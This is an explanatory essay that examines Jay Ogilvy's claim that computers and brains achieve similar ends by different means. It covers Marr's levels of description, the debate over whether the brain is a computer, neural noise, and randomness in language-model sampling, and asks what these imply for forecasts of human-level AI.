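# Do computers and human brains achieve similar ends by fundamentally different means, and what does the difference mean for AI forecasts?

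## The argument and the background it needs

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a race in which machines catch up with people and then pull ahead. An old objection holds that this picture is wrong from the start because computers and brains work in such different ways. The philosopher Jay Ogilvy made this objection in *The Promise and the Threat of AI*, a column that the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor published on 3 January 2018 and that the risk-analysis company RANE now carries in full. Ogilvy wrote that people who argue over when AI will overtake human intelligence picture the two "on the same racetrack", but that computers and minds "achieve similar ends through vastly different means".

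An end here is what a system achieves, such as a correct sum or a won game of chess. The means are the procedure and the physical process that produce it. The same-racetrack assumption is that human and machine intelligence are on the same course, so one can be ahead of the other.

### Ogilvy's argument step by step

Ogilvy was writing a short column for general readers and did not number the steps. Put in order, they run like this:

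1. Computers are exact and deterministic: the same input gives the same output every time. Brains are noisy, or stochastic, which means that chance plays a part in what they do.
2. Computers follow algorithms, which are fixed step-by-step procedures. Minds aim at meanings.
3. Computers run unambiguous code on hardware. Brains run in living tissue, where the nerve cells sit in "a bath of blood and hormones and neurotransmitters".
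4. So computers and brains work by fundamentally different means.
5. One thing can overtake another only if both are on one track.

Conclusion: forecasts in which AI overtakes human intelligence rest on a confusion.

The column never states premise 5 explicitly, and the conclusion also needs the claim that things which work by different means must be on different tracks. Ogilvy's own example counts against that claim. He grants that a whale and a submarine both make forward progress, though they move through water in quite different ways. A submarine can therefore overtake a whale, and we can measure when it does. To reach the conclusion, a critic has to give some reason why intelligence has nothing that corresponds to distance through water, and the contrast between silicon and tissue does not by itself provide one.

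Ogilvy also concedes, fairly, that "we know shockingly little about how the brain works", which makes it harder to be confident that the means are *vastly* different. He does claim to know that the brain is not a hard-wired circuit board.

The conclusion could mean that machines will never match people, a prediction that a machine matching people would refute. It could also be a claim about concepts, that "ahead" and "behind" have no clear meaning when comparing a computer with a mind. No test score could refute that claim on its own. The two readings conflict, because if the words have no clear meaning, "machines will always be behind" is as empty as "machines will soon be ahead". Ogilvy's complaint about the racetrack fits the claim about concepts, but he describes the writers he quotes with most approval as believing that AI will never rival human cognition, which is the prediction.

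Ogilvy did not present either reading as reassuring. He wrote that AI may still carry a "potential for disaster", a phrase he took from the neuroanthropologist Terrence Deacon, who likens computers to the golem of Jewish folklore, a clay servant without discernment. He also wrote that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had both warned about AI, "aren't crazy". His larger worry, which he shares with Adriana Braga and Robert Logan, is that people will come to see their own intelligence as mere computation and think less of it. The potential for disaster matters for forecasts because a system that works nothing like a brain can still do damage, or take over a job, if its outputs are good enough. Some warnings about AI would therefore still hold even if premises 1 to 4 were all true.

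The column mixes three questions: whether computers and brains work by different means, whether machines can match human performance, and whether machines understand anything or are conscious. Someone can believe the means differ and still answer yes or no to each of the other two questions.

### The forecasts Ogilvy had in view

Ogilvy traces the case for concern to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human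 intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

A gap remains between a machine as clever as an ordinary person and an ultraintelligent one, which would far surpass everybody. Good guessed that if engineers could build the first, it was "fairly probable" that they could build the second for twice the money.

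Ogilvy quotes only the famous passage. The rest of Good's paper fits premises 1 and 2 rather poorly, because Good expected a very large artificial neural network rather than a rigid calculator. It would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, and it would handle the meanings of statements, because storing meanings takes less space than storing every possible wording. Learning would also involve chance. Each artificial connection would have a small probability of strengthening by one step after a successful use, and a small probability of weakening by one step after long disuse. He reasoned that if every use changed the connection for certain, the strengths would vary too quickly for the machine to be useful.

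Good also recognised that brains and computers differ. He expected computers to become perhaps a million times faster than the brain, pulse for pulse, while the brain did vastly more things at once, so he inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel". He was not certain, because neurons are unreliable and a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations. Good, who made the classic forecast that machines would overtake people, therefore accepted much of premise 4 and saw no obstacle in it. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine compares its results with people's, activity by activity. He was wrong about the date, though, as he thought it "more probable than not" that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

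The computer scientist Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, attacked the single track in *Ask Not Can Machines Think* (Norvig, 2015). He complained that Good's passage turns intelligence into a "monolithic superpower". He pointed out that the smartest person is not always the most successful, and that some problems need more computing power than anyone will ever have, however clever the solver. These objections bear on premise 5 and on how much an intelligence explosion could achieve, and they would be just as strong if brains and computers worked in the same way.

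Ogilvy's direct target was a more recent book, *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017). Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, sorted opinions about AI by two questions: when, if ever, AI will match humans on any cognitive task, and whether that will be good for humanity. He thought three schools deserved to be taken seriously. Digital utopians mostly expect human-level AI within twenty to a hundred years and welcome it. Techno-skeptics think it is too hard to build for it to arrive within the next few hundred years, and see no point in worrying now. The beneficial-AI movement thinks it may well arrive this century and wants safety research to start early, because a good outcome is not guaranteed. A fourth group, the luddites, expect a bad outcome and oppose AI.

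Ogilvy's retelling changes the techno-skeptics' position to the belief that AI will *never* rival human cognition, and he counts Deacon, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier among them. Tegmark's examples are the AI researcher Andrew Ng and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubt that it will happen soon. Brooks told him he was "100%" sure it would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime. Someone who holds that view can still accept the racetrack metaphor and think the machines are very far behind.

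Ogilvy charges that the grouping assumes a racetrack, but it concerns only when machines will do as well as people at every cognitive task. That question is about ends, and it would still make sense if the computational metaphor, the habit of describing the brain in words taken from computers, were entirely misleading. Ogilvy's suspicion does have some basis in the book's vocabulary, because Tegmark uses the metaphor heavily. He calls a person's knowledge and skills "software", compares learning French to installing a module, and estimates that a person's synapses hold roughly 100 terabytes of information, against about a gigabyte in the DNA.

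### Where the submarine came from

Ogilvy bases his comparison of a whale and a submarine on a remark by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, which he found in an essay by the journalist William Poundstone. In *Can Submarines Swim?*, Poundstone (2015) used the remark to suggest that people focus too much on human-like machines, when computers have done best at jobs that humans do badly, such as sorting lists. Ogilvy added the whale and the lesson that it and the submarine reach the same result by different means.

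The submarine comparison comes from Dijkstra (1984), *The threats to computing science*, a keynote talk at a regional computing conference in Austin, Texas, in November 1984. Dijkstra was explaining why his field had been so unsure of its own subject, and he partly blamed its founders. John von Neumann had drawn analogies between computers and the brain that Dijkstra thought "worthy of a medieval thinker". Turing had looked for criteria to settle whether machines can think, a question Dijkstra called "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". Dijkstra then moved on without comparing how submarines and fish travel through water or drawing any conclusion about what machines will be able to do.

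Dijkstra also made the remark in a note that van Tuyl (2012) translated into English as *How unimportant it is whether submarines can swim (EWD1056)*. He recalled that a magazine had asked him for an article on whether computers can think, and that he had declined because the topic was as unimportant as whether submarines can swim. The editor, a sociologist, wrote back that he found the submarine question very interesting too.

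Norvig takes the remark to be about words. Russian speakers say that submarines swim and English speakers don't, but this difference doesn't affect what a submarine can do. Norvig's reading seems closer to the original than Ogilvy's use of the remark. It also fits Dijkstra's later talk on teaching, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, where he treated computers as a "radical novelty" and complained that people plan for tomorrow in yesterday's vocabulary.

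Dijkstra doesn't clearly support either side of the present dispute. In the Austin talk he called the general-purpose computer a handy device for implementing "any thinkable mechanism", which doesn't suggest a machine limited to one narrow way of working. But he also mocked the "dogma" that machines can do whatever people do, only better and cheaper.

### Chips, neurons and trained networks

Premises 1 to 3 contrast computers with brains, and to judge them a reader needs a rough idea of what is inside each.

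A digital computer stores and processes information as bits, each either 0 or 1, which a chip represents as low or high voltages. The chip is built from transistors, tiny switches in which one voltage controls whether current flows. A few transistors make a logic gate, which might, for example, output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Engineers combine gates into circuits that add and compare numbers, and a large modern chip holds tens of billions of transistors or more. A clock, a regular electrical pulse, keeps the circuits in step. The voltages settle between ticks, and the circuit stores the result at each tick. Current processors tick a few billion times a second. A program is a list of instructions, stored in memory as bits, that determines which operation the circuits carry out next.

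The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron has branching fibres that collect signals and one long fibre, the axon, that sends them on. When incoming signals push the small voltage across its outer membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the axon. Many neurons fire only a few times a second, but some can fire several hundred times. At the end of the axon, the spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another cell, where it can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. A typical neuron has thousands of synapses, and their strengths change with experience, which is a large part of how animals learn. Other chemicals, including hormones, spread more widely and alter how whole groups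 of neurons respond, and these are the "bath" in premise 3.

An artificial neural network borrows the general idea and drops most of the biology. Its units are numbers in a computer's memory. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and b at zero, the total is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is positive, so the unit outputs 0.6. Large networks have billions of weights or more. Their units are in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

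No programmer chooses the weights. They start out random, and training sets them. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss, L, measures how bad its answer was. The computer then works out, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η (eta) is the step size, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. A very large number of these steps produces a trained network.

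A language model is a trained network that works on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network produces a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If there were only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. In the main phase of training, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a higher p means a lower loss. Developers then usually train the model further, on human ratings of its answers or on tasks that a program can check. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

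"Computer" can therefore mean either the chip and its code or the trained language model in Ogilvy's premises. The chip carries out exact instructions, and people wrote the code that runs the training. But how the model handles a sentence depends on weights that nobody wrote, and no line of the code contains the rule for where an adjective goes.

### Levels of description

Whether two systems use "the same means" depends on the level at which one compares them. In *Vision* (1982), the British neuroscientist David Marr argued that a full explanation of a system that processes information has to cover three levels. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and how the system represents its information. The implementation level describes the physical material.

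The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* explains the levels with the usual teaching example, a cash register. The computational level is the theory of addition, including the rule that order makes no difference. The algorithm adds the least significant digits first and carries when the sum exceeds 9. The implementation is wires and transistors. A register that worked in binary would need a different algorithm, and one built with brass wheels would have a different implementation, but both would still add.

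Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. We need aerodynamics to make sense of the feathers. Flight also illustrates what philosophers call multiple realisability, the idea that one function can have many physical forms. A bird and an aeroplane both stay up because their wings push air downwards. The bird gets both lift and thrust from flapping wings of muscle, bone and feather, while the aeroplane gets lift from rigid metal wings and thrust from its engines. It makes sense to ask which is faster or can carry more. But an aeroplane can carry three hundred passengers across an ocean and a bird can land on a twig, so it makes less sense to ask which is better at flying in general.

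Marr gave his own example from vision, comparing a mathematical formula, a slice of retina (the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye) and the circuit diagram of a silicon chip. The formula, ∇²G \* I, blurs an image I slightly (the G) and then measures how the brightness curves from point to point, which helps to locate edges. Marr believed that part of the retina does roughly this, and Graham Nudd of the Hughes Research Laboratories had built the chip to do it at the speed of television. Marr wrote that the three are similar at the most general level of description. He added that the retina does much else, and that a physiologist or a chemist would rightly want a different account. The example supports multiple realisability for one early step in seeing. It cannot show that every mental function would survive a change of material, and biological naturalists, who tie consciousness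 to features of living systems, deny that consciousness would.

Marr's levels help clarify Ogilvy's premises. Premise 3, on tissue and hardware, concerns implementation. So does most of premise 1, although chance can also be part of a procedure, as it was in Good's design. Premise 2 seems to describe the computer at one level and the mind at another. A schoolchild doing long division follows an algorithm and is also trying to find out how many sweets each friend will get, so "follows an algorithm" and "aims at meanings" are compatible as they stand. Premise 4 holds in a strong sense only if brains and computers use different procedures. If they differed only in material, the difference might be like that between a brass cash register and an electronic one.

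But the levels are only partly independent, which gives the critic some support. Marr thought the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware. Living tissue may suit procedures that run in parallel, while the digital computers of his day suited procedures that run one step at a time. He suspected that the brain's hardware had limited what people can see. In simple cases, a computer can solve the equations for working out an object's shape from its shading, but neurons may have no easy way to do so. People are rather poor at judging shape from shading alone, and Marr guessed that the brain uses a "poor man's version" of the method, which relies on simple assumptions that often fail.

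## Whether the brain is a computer

Ogilvy's first three premises contrast computers with brains. Many neuroscientists would object to that contrast because they think a brain is a computer, and some of them mean it literally. In *Is the Brain a Computer?*, the neuroscientist Michael Halassa answers "almost certainly yes" for single neurons, small circuits and large networks.

In 2015, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the view that the brain is a computer in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, published in The New York Times. He and two colleagues had proposed a starting point for thinking about the brain, the field programmable gate array, which is a chip made of many small logic blocks that engineers can configure separately, so that one block does arithmetic while another looks things up in a table. Marcus did not think the brain literally is such a chip. A year later, the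 psychologist Robert Epstein argued the opposite in *The empty brain*, published in the magazine Aeon. He claimed that brains do not process information or store memories, and that nobody will ever find a copy of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in one. "We are organisms, not computers. Get over it," he wrote. A writer for Nautilus answered that line in *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information*.

Epstein's point about Beethoven counts against the idea that a brain stores music the way a laptop stores a file. But a trained network runs on a computer, and nobody could read the score in its weights either, even if it can write out the opening bars. Marcus and Epstein seem to have been thinking of different kinds of computer.

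### Two meanings of "computer"

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at the Mila institute in Quebec, and Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind argued in 2022 that the whole dispute comes from a confusion of this kind. They distinguish two meanings, one of which comes from computer science.

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a finite list of instructions. He wanted to make precise what mathematicians call an effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives the result in finitely many steps, can be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil, and requires no insight. Long division is an example. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church,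 is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. A function is computable if an effective method exists for working out its values.

Turing also showed that a single universal machine can do the work of any other Turing machine if its tape contains that machine's instructions. Modern computers are universal in this sense, within the limits of their time and memory. Even so, most functions have no program that computes them. All possible programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many functions, even on whole numbers, to number this way.

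Richards and Lillicrap say that when computer scientists call something a computer, they mean physical machinery that could in principle compute any computable function. Silicon doesn't come into it, and researchers speak of DNA computers and quantum computers without any sense of metaphor. Richards and Lillicrap give three reasons for thinking that brains qualify:

1. Brains are physical, and hardly any brain scientist doubts it.
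2. A person with pencil and paper can in theory work through any program that a laptop can run.
3. Real neural circuits can probably do whatever artificial neural networks can, and mathematicians have shown that artificial networks can implement any computable function.

The words "in principle" in the definition set aside size, memory, time, energy and noise, since no actual laptop could finish every program either. The machinery also has to be general. A thrown ball follows a parabola, which is a computable function, but the ball can compute only the functions that describe its own flight, so it doesn't count as a computer.

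Outside computer science, people use the word "computer" for a man-made device that works through a program one step at a time. Brains do a vast number of things at once, spread what they store over many cells, and control a body whose movements keep changing what the senses receive. In the everyday sense, then, brains are not computers or much like them. Richards and Lillicrap conclude that the dispute is semantic and that researchers should drop it, say which meaning they intend, and ask what kind of computer the brain is.

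"Computational" may have more than two meanings. The philosopher Vincent Müller reports in *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) that he counted nine definitions of the word in a single exchange between Steven Pinker and Jerry Fodor. The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin objects to ending a discussion with "it's just semantics". In *Metaphors We Live By* (2022), a commentary on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's book of the same name, he replies that "meaning is all that matters".

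### Who programs the brain?

The neuroscientist Romain Brette answered Richards and Lillicrap in *Brains as Computers* (2022). He agreed that people should state their definition of a computer, but thought this one left out the main thing, which is that a computer can be programmed. In his view this is true of electronic, analog and quantum computers alike, and a program is a set of explicit instructions that fixes in advance what the machine will do.

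His counterexample to the third reason is a very large pile of electronic components. Somebody could in theory wire some of the components into a circuit to compute any computable function. The pile is still not a computer, because it contains no machinery that takes instructions and builds the circuit.

The mathematical results behind that reason show that some network can compute or approximate each function. They do not show that one brain, with its existing wiring, could do so for every function. The second reason still holds, because Brette accepts that an educated person who can follow written instructions is literally, if trivially, a computer. He denies that this is true of brains, cats or young children. Whether seeing and walking are also forms of calculation is a separate question.

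If the brain is programmable, something must program it. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield thought the mind did, which fit his belief that mind and brain are separate. Few neuroscientists now agree. Evolution is a poor candidate, since natural selection works on random changes and doesn't produce instructions. The brain programs itself only in a loose sense. A cat can learn, but it cannot rewire its own brain to play chess, even if an outsider with unlimited skill could.

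A defender of the computer view might reply that synaptic strengths are the program. In The Transmitter's excerpt from his 2026 book *The brain, in theory*, Brette answers that a modeller can set a parameter at will, whereas synaptic strengths change lawfully as part of the brain's own activity. He also denies that organisms have separable hardware and software. A trained network is more like a computer in this respect, because engineers fix its weights before release and can overwrite them.

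### Laws and algorithms

Brette's other main distinction is between an algorithm and a law. An algorithm breaks a task into a finite set of elementary operations, carried out in some order. The planets move according to laws, but they do not carry out a list of operations to determine their next position. Brette also cites the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. The engine spins two weighted arms. When it speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again. No part of the governor measures the speed, compares it with a target and then works out a correction.

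The standard description of a spiking neuron, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, is a law of this sort:

C × dV/dt = I − (sodium current) − (potassium current) − (leak current)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is the current coming in. The sodium and potassium currents depend on V and on how many channels in the membrane are open, so all these quantities change together. In the neuron they change continuously, while a computer can simulate them by advancing V in many small steps.

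A simpler equation, dx/dt = −x with x starting at 1, illustrates the difference. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) solves an equation of this form in two ways. The digital program repeatedly replaces x with x − 0.01x. After 100 steps, which stand for one unit of time, x is about 0.366, while the exact answer is about 0.368. The analog computer has a circuit whose voltage obeys the equation, so the voltage is the answer at every moment. The paper counts both as computation, although the analog machine follows no step-by-step algorithm. If this is right, then even if Brette shows that neurons run no algorithm, he has not shown that they do not compute.

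Brette also objects to the vocabulary. A "computer" was originally a person who did calculations. Engineers borrowed that word, along with "memory", for their machines, and neuroscientists then borrowed the words back to explain the mind. Brette thinks this circularity makes the metaphor appealing, because it seems to connect brain and mind using terms that originally came from the mind.

Gomez-Marin adds that earlier writers compared the brain to hydraulic automata, clocks and telegraphs. Gomez-Marin also recounts that IBM's marketing team in France avoided a name that sounded like "calculator" in 1955, and French speakers now say *ordinateur*, which suggests something that puts things in order. This history is a reason for caution about comparing the brain to a computer, but the discarded metaphors cannot show that the current one is wrong.

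### Walls, rocks and word processors

If computing requires neither a program nor an algorithm, it becomes hard to say what does not compute. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system performs a computation if its states can be matched to the computation's states so that the changes correspond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates how little this requires with a rock that passes through four temperatures as it warms in the morning sun. If we label the first and third temperatures 0 and the second and fourth 1, the rock has computed the sequence 0101 by Putnam's test. In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a simple kind of abstract machine) that has no inputs or outputs.

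In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address first printed in 1990, the philosopher John Searle (2002) applied the same reasoning to the wall behind him. Some pattern of moving molecules in the wall must have the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor, so the wall was running WordStar. A big enough wall would be running any program the brain runs, so the claim that the brain is a computer would be true but uninformative.

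The philosophers David Chalmers and Jack Copeland replied that a real computation must also determine what would have happened in other circumstances. If a typist had pressed a different key, a laptop running WordStar would have shown a different letter. Nobody has matched the wall's states to the letters the laptop would have shown. Copeland added that a person who draws up such a matching afterwards has done all the computing.

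Searle allowed that a tighter definition might exclude the wall, but he thought the more basic problem was that computation is not a physical feature of an object, as mass is. Something is a 0 or a 1 only if somebody treats it as one, much as an object is a chair only for people who sit on it. This argument applies to laptops as well as brains. On Searle's view, a laptop computes only relative to its users, though this makes it no worse at arithmetic.

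The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini offers a stricter test that requires no interpreter. On his mechanistic account, a system computes if it has organised parts whose function is to process signals according to rules, and if those rules depend only on features that different materials could carry. A rock does not compute because it has no parts with functions, and a stomach does not because digestion depends on particular chemicals. The account also allows for mistakes. A broken calculator that prints the wrong sum has failed at its function, whereas under Putnam's early test it would have computed something else.

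Piccinini thinks brains are computers, though of an unusual kind. In *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation* he recalls a 2013 paper in which he and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argued that neural computation is, in general, not digital. Digital signals are strings of separate symbols whose order matters, while analog signals vary continuously. Neural spikes are separate events, but their rate can rise and fall gradually, so Piccinini and Bahar concluded that spike trains are neither digital nor analog.

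In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, the philosopher Corey Maley (2022) says the brain is probably analog. In his example, a digital machine stores the number 86 as 01010110, with a separate voltage for each digit, while an analog machine can store it as 86 volts. Maley defines a computer as a mechanism that manipulates representations by changing the property that does the representing. One such mechanism is in a moth that hears a hunting bat. The louder the bat, the faster certain neurons fire, and depending on the firing rate, other neurons make the moth either steer away or make erratic evasive moves such as folding its wings. Maley counts this circuit as a computer even though nobody programmed it and it computes only one thing, so he rejects both Brette's requirement and that of Richards and Lillicrap. Neuroscientists could refute his claim that the brain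 is a computer by finding that brains contain no representations.

Maley criticizes Piccinini's account in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*. Kirchhoff objects in *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley* that Marr's edge-finding formula assumes a blur that extends to infinity, so no physical system computes it exactly. That is true, but it applies to silicon chips as much as to retinas.

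### Applying the definitions

The definitions agree about laptops and disagree about almost everything else.

| What makes something a computer | Laptop | Thrown ball | Person with pencil and paper | Cat | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could in principle compute any computable function (Richards and Lillicrap) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if real neurons can do what artificial ones can | Yes, with a loop and enough memory |
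| It is a man-made device that works step by step (everyday use) | Yes | No | No | No | The chip is one; the network fits badly |
| It is programmable (Brette) | Yes | No | Yes, trivially | No | The chip is; the network only if following a prompt counts |
| Its states can be matched to those of a computation (Putnam's early test) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its parts have the function of processing signals by rule (Piccinini) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
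| It manipulates representations in the right way (Maley) | Yes | No | Yes, if the symbols stand for something | Yes, if its neurons represent things | Yes, if its numbers represent things |

The two sides differ most clearly over the cat. Richards and Lillicrap have to rely on what its neurons could do if arranged differently, while Brette asks what anyone can instruct the cat to do. The trained network is also hard to classify, because one pass through it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and so cannot compute every function unaided. It comes closer to Turing's clerk when software runs it repeatedly and lets it record intermediate results.

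### What the definitions imply for forecasts

If Richards and Lillicrap are right, a person with enough time and paper can do whatever a laptop can. But the definition does not imply that a computer can do whatever a brain can, which is the claim a forecaster of human-level AI needs.

People often argue from the Church-Turing thesis that a digital computer could simulate the brain's operations. Searle thought this followed trivially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the inference, because Church and Turing were writing about what a human clerk can calculate by rote. Whether a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, to any chosen accuracy, depends on the laws of physics and remains an open question. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks human thought goes beyond computation, but nobody has convincingly shown a brain doing so.

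Even if brains are analog, it does not follow that a digital computer cannot compute what they do. Ulmann and colleagues report that an idealised analog computer that can tolerate small disturbances computes exactly the same functions as a Turing machine. Some analog models appear more powerful only because they assume infinitely precise quantities. The equivalence result is about a mathematical model, which the brain may not fit.

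If Brette is right, the forecast that engineers will read the brain's program out of its tissue and run it on a chip loses support, because its proponents would have to show that there is a program to read. Forecasts that concern only results don't depend on the brain having a program. Computers predict eclipses very well, for example, even though the solar system runs no algorithm.

A critic who argues that no computer can match the brain because the brain is not a computer must also assume that computers can match only other computers. One of Searle's examples counts against that assumption. He remarked that his word processor simulated a typewriter better than any AI program he knew of simulated the brain, and that nobody would conclude that typewriters had been running word-processing programs. He was right about typewriters, but the word processor still produced letters and replaced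 the typewriter in most offices.

The example works because a typewriter produces text, which a simulation can also produce. A simulated chess player likewise makes real moves, but a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, so the argument applies more easily to calculation, writing and planning than to digestion. The argument also leaves out that a digital machine might be able to reproduce what a brain does but need too many steps to be practical.

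## Determinism, noise and precision

Ogilvy's first premise conflates two properties of computers, exactness and determinism. A calculator that rounds every answer to two digits is deterministic but inexact, because it gives the same slightly wrong answer every time. A program that estimates the odds in a card game by dealing ten thousand random hands involves chance, even though it does every sum correctly. Claims about brains need similar care, because a neuron may respond differently on two occasions either by chance or because something the experimenter couldn't see had changed.

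### Noise in the brain

When an animal sees the same picture repeatedly, a neuron in its visual cortex rarely fires the same train of spikes twice. Part of this variability comes from shifts in attention or from the activity of surrounding cells just beforehand. Neuroscientists reserve the word "noise" for random disturbances that carry no signal, and much of the brain's noise begins with single molecules.

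An ion channel is a protein pore that lets charged atoms cross a cell's membrane. Heat makes it open and shut at random, with odds that depend on the voltage across the membrane. In a large enough cell, these random openings average out. The squid's giant axon, which can be a millimetre thick, appears to behave deterministically. Many axons in a mammal's brain are thousands of times thinner. In an axon less than about 0.3 micrometres across, a single sodium channel opening by chance can set off a spike without any input. Below about 0.1 micrometres, false spikes would be so common that the axon would be useless for carrying messages, and the thinnest axons in nature are about that size.

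Synapses are even less reliable. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* puts the chance that an arriving spike releases any neurotransmitter at between 0.2 and 0.8 for synapses in the central nervous system, and experiments in living animals point to the low end. The response also varies in size, with a standard deviation of more than 20% of the average at many synapses. Known kinds of molecular noise are enough to explain this variation.

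The machinery that generates spikes is much more precise, as Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) found in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*. In living slices of rat cortex, they blocked the synapses with drugs and injected current directly into single neurons. When they held the current steady for 0.9 seconds, small differences between trials added up, and the standard deviation of spike timing grew from about 0.6 milliseconds at the first spike to about 31 milliseconds at the last. They then added rapid fluctuations like those a neuron receives from its many synapses, and repeated the same fluctuations on every trial. Most spikes then fell within about a millisecond of the same moments throughout the trial. Small disturbances shift a spike's timing less when a sudden rise in current triggers it than when the current is steady.

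Mainen and Sejnowski deliberately isolated the step in which a neuron turns input into spikes. Their result suggests that a cortical neuron can do this almost deterministically for a given input, but it doesn't show how reliably the input arrives across real synapses.

So premise 1 is right that chance plays a part in what brains do, but how large a part is unsettled. Irregular spikes may carry information, because an efficient code looks random to anyone who can't read it. In complicated tasks, much of the variability in people's behaviour may come from the rough methods their brains use to draw conclusions, with noise adding relatively little.

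### What noise might be for

Noise can be useful. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* mentions three proposals: noise might help neurons detect weak signals, stop them from all firing at the same time, or let the brain compute with probabilities.

In the first effect, stochastic resonance, noise makes a faint signal easier to detect. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 1.0, and a rhythmic signal peaks at 0.8. Without noise, the neuron never fires. With random fluctuations of around 0.2, it sometimes fires, mostly near the peaks, so other cells can pick up the rhythm. With very large fluctuations, it fires all the time and the rhythm is lost. Experiments have found similar effects in the senses of crayfish, sharks and crickets, and have shown that added noise can change how paddlefish behave and how well people keep their balance.

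Buesing and colleagues' proposal about probabilities is more ambitious. Suppose a blurred shape is 70% likely to be a cat and 30% likely to be a rabbit. On the sampling hypothesis, brain activity moves at random between a "cat" pattern and a "rabbit" pattern and spends about 70% of its time in the first, whereas a brain could instead represent each probability with a steady signal. Noise keeps the activity moving, and other circuits can recover the probability by averaging over time.

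There is good evidence that brains take account of uncertainty. When people judge an object by sight and touch together, they give more weight to the more reliable sense. Each sense's weight is roughly proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its errors. If σ is 1 centimetre for sight and 2 centimetres for touch, the weights are 1 and 1/4, or 80% and 20%. But this shows only that behaviour reflects the probabilities. Several mechanisms could produce that behaviour, and nobody has established that the brain uses sampling.

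If the sampling hypothesis is correct, noise makes the brain more like some computer programs. Statisticians have long used Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling, to estimate probabilities that are too complicated to calculate exactly.

### Where chance enters a language model

Transistors are noisy too, because heat also disturbs the electrons in a chip. A chip is exact because each logic gate pushes its output back towards the high or the low voltage, so a small disturbance dies out before the next gate passes it on. Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that "strictly speaking there are no such machines" as those that jump between separate states. He explained that everything moves continuously, but that it is convenient to treat a light switch as either on or off.

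Programmers then add chance deliberately. In a language model, they add it at the step where the software picks a token, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the software picks lower-scoring tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. The earlier example, with scores of 2 and 0, assumed a temperature of 1, which gave the first token a probability of 0.88. That probability rises to 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.73 at 2. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score.

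The random numbers usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks patternless but depends entirely on a starting number, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, therefore describe the same step in two ways. Before anyone fixes the seed, the reply is a random sample from the model's probabilities. Once the seed, weights, text so far, sampling method and details of the arithmetic are all fixed, so is the reply.

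A defender of premise 1 could say that the model is deterministic after all, with the seed as part of its starting state. That is correct, but it matters little, because an engineer could replace the generator with a device that measures physical noise, and users would see no difference. Turing described digital computers with a "random element" and noted that observers cannot normally tell whether a machine has one, because making its choices depend on the digits of π would produce a similar effect.

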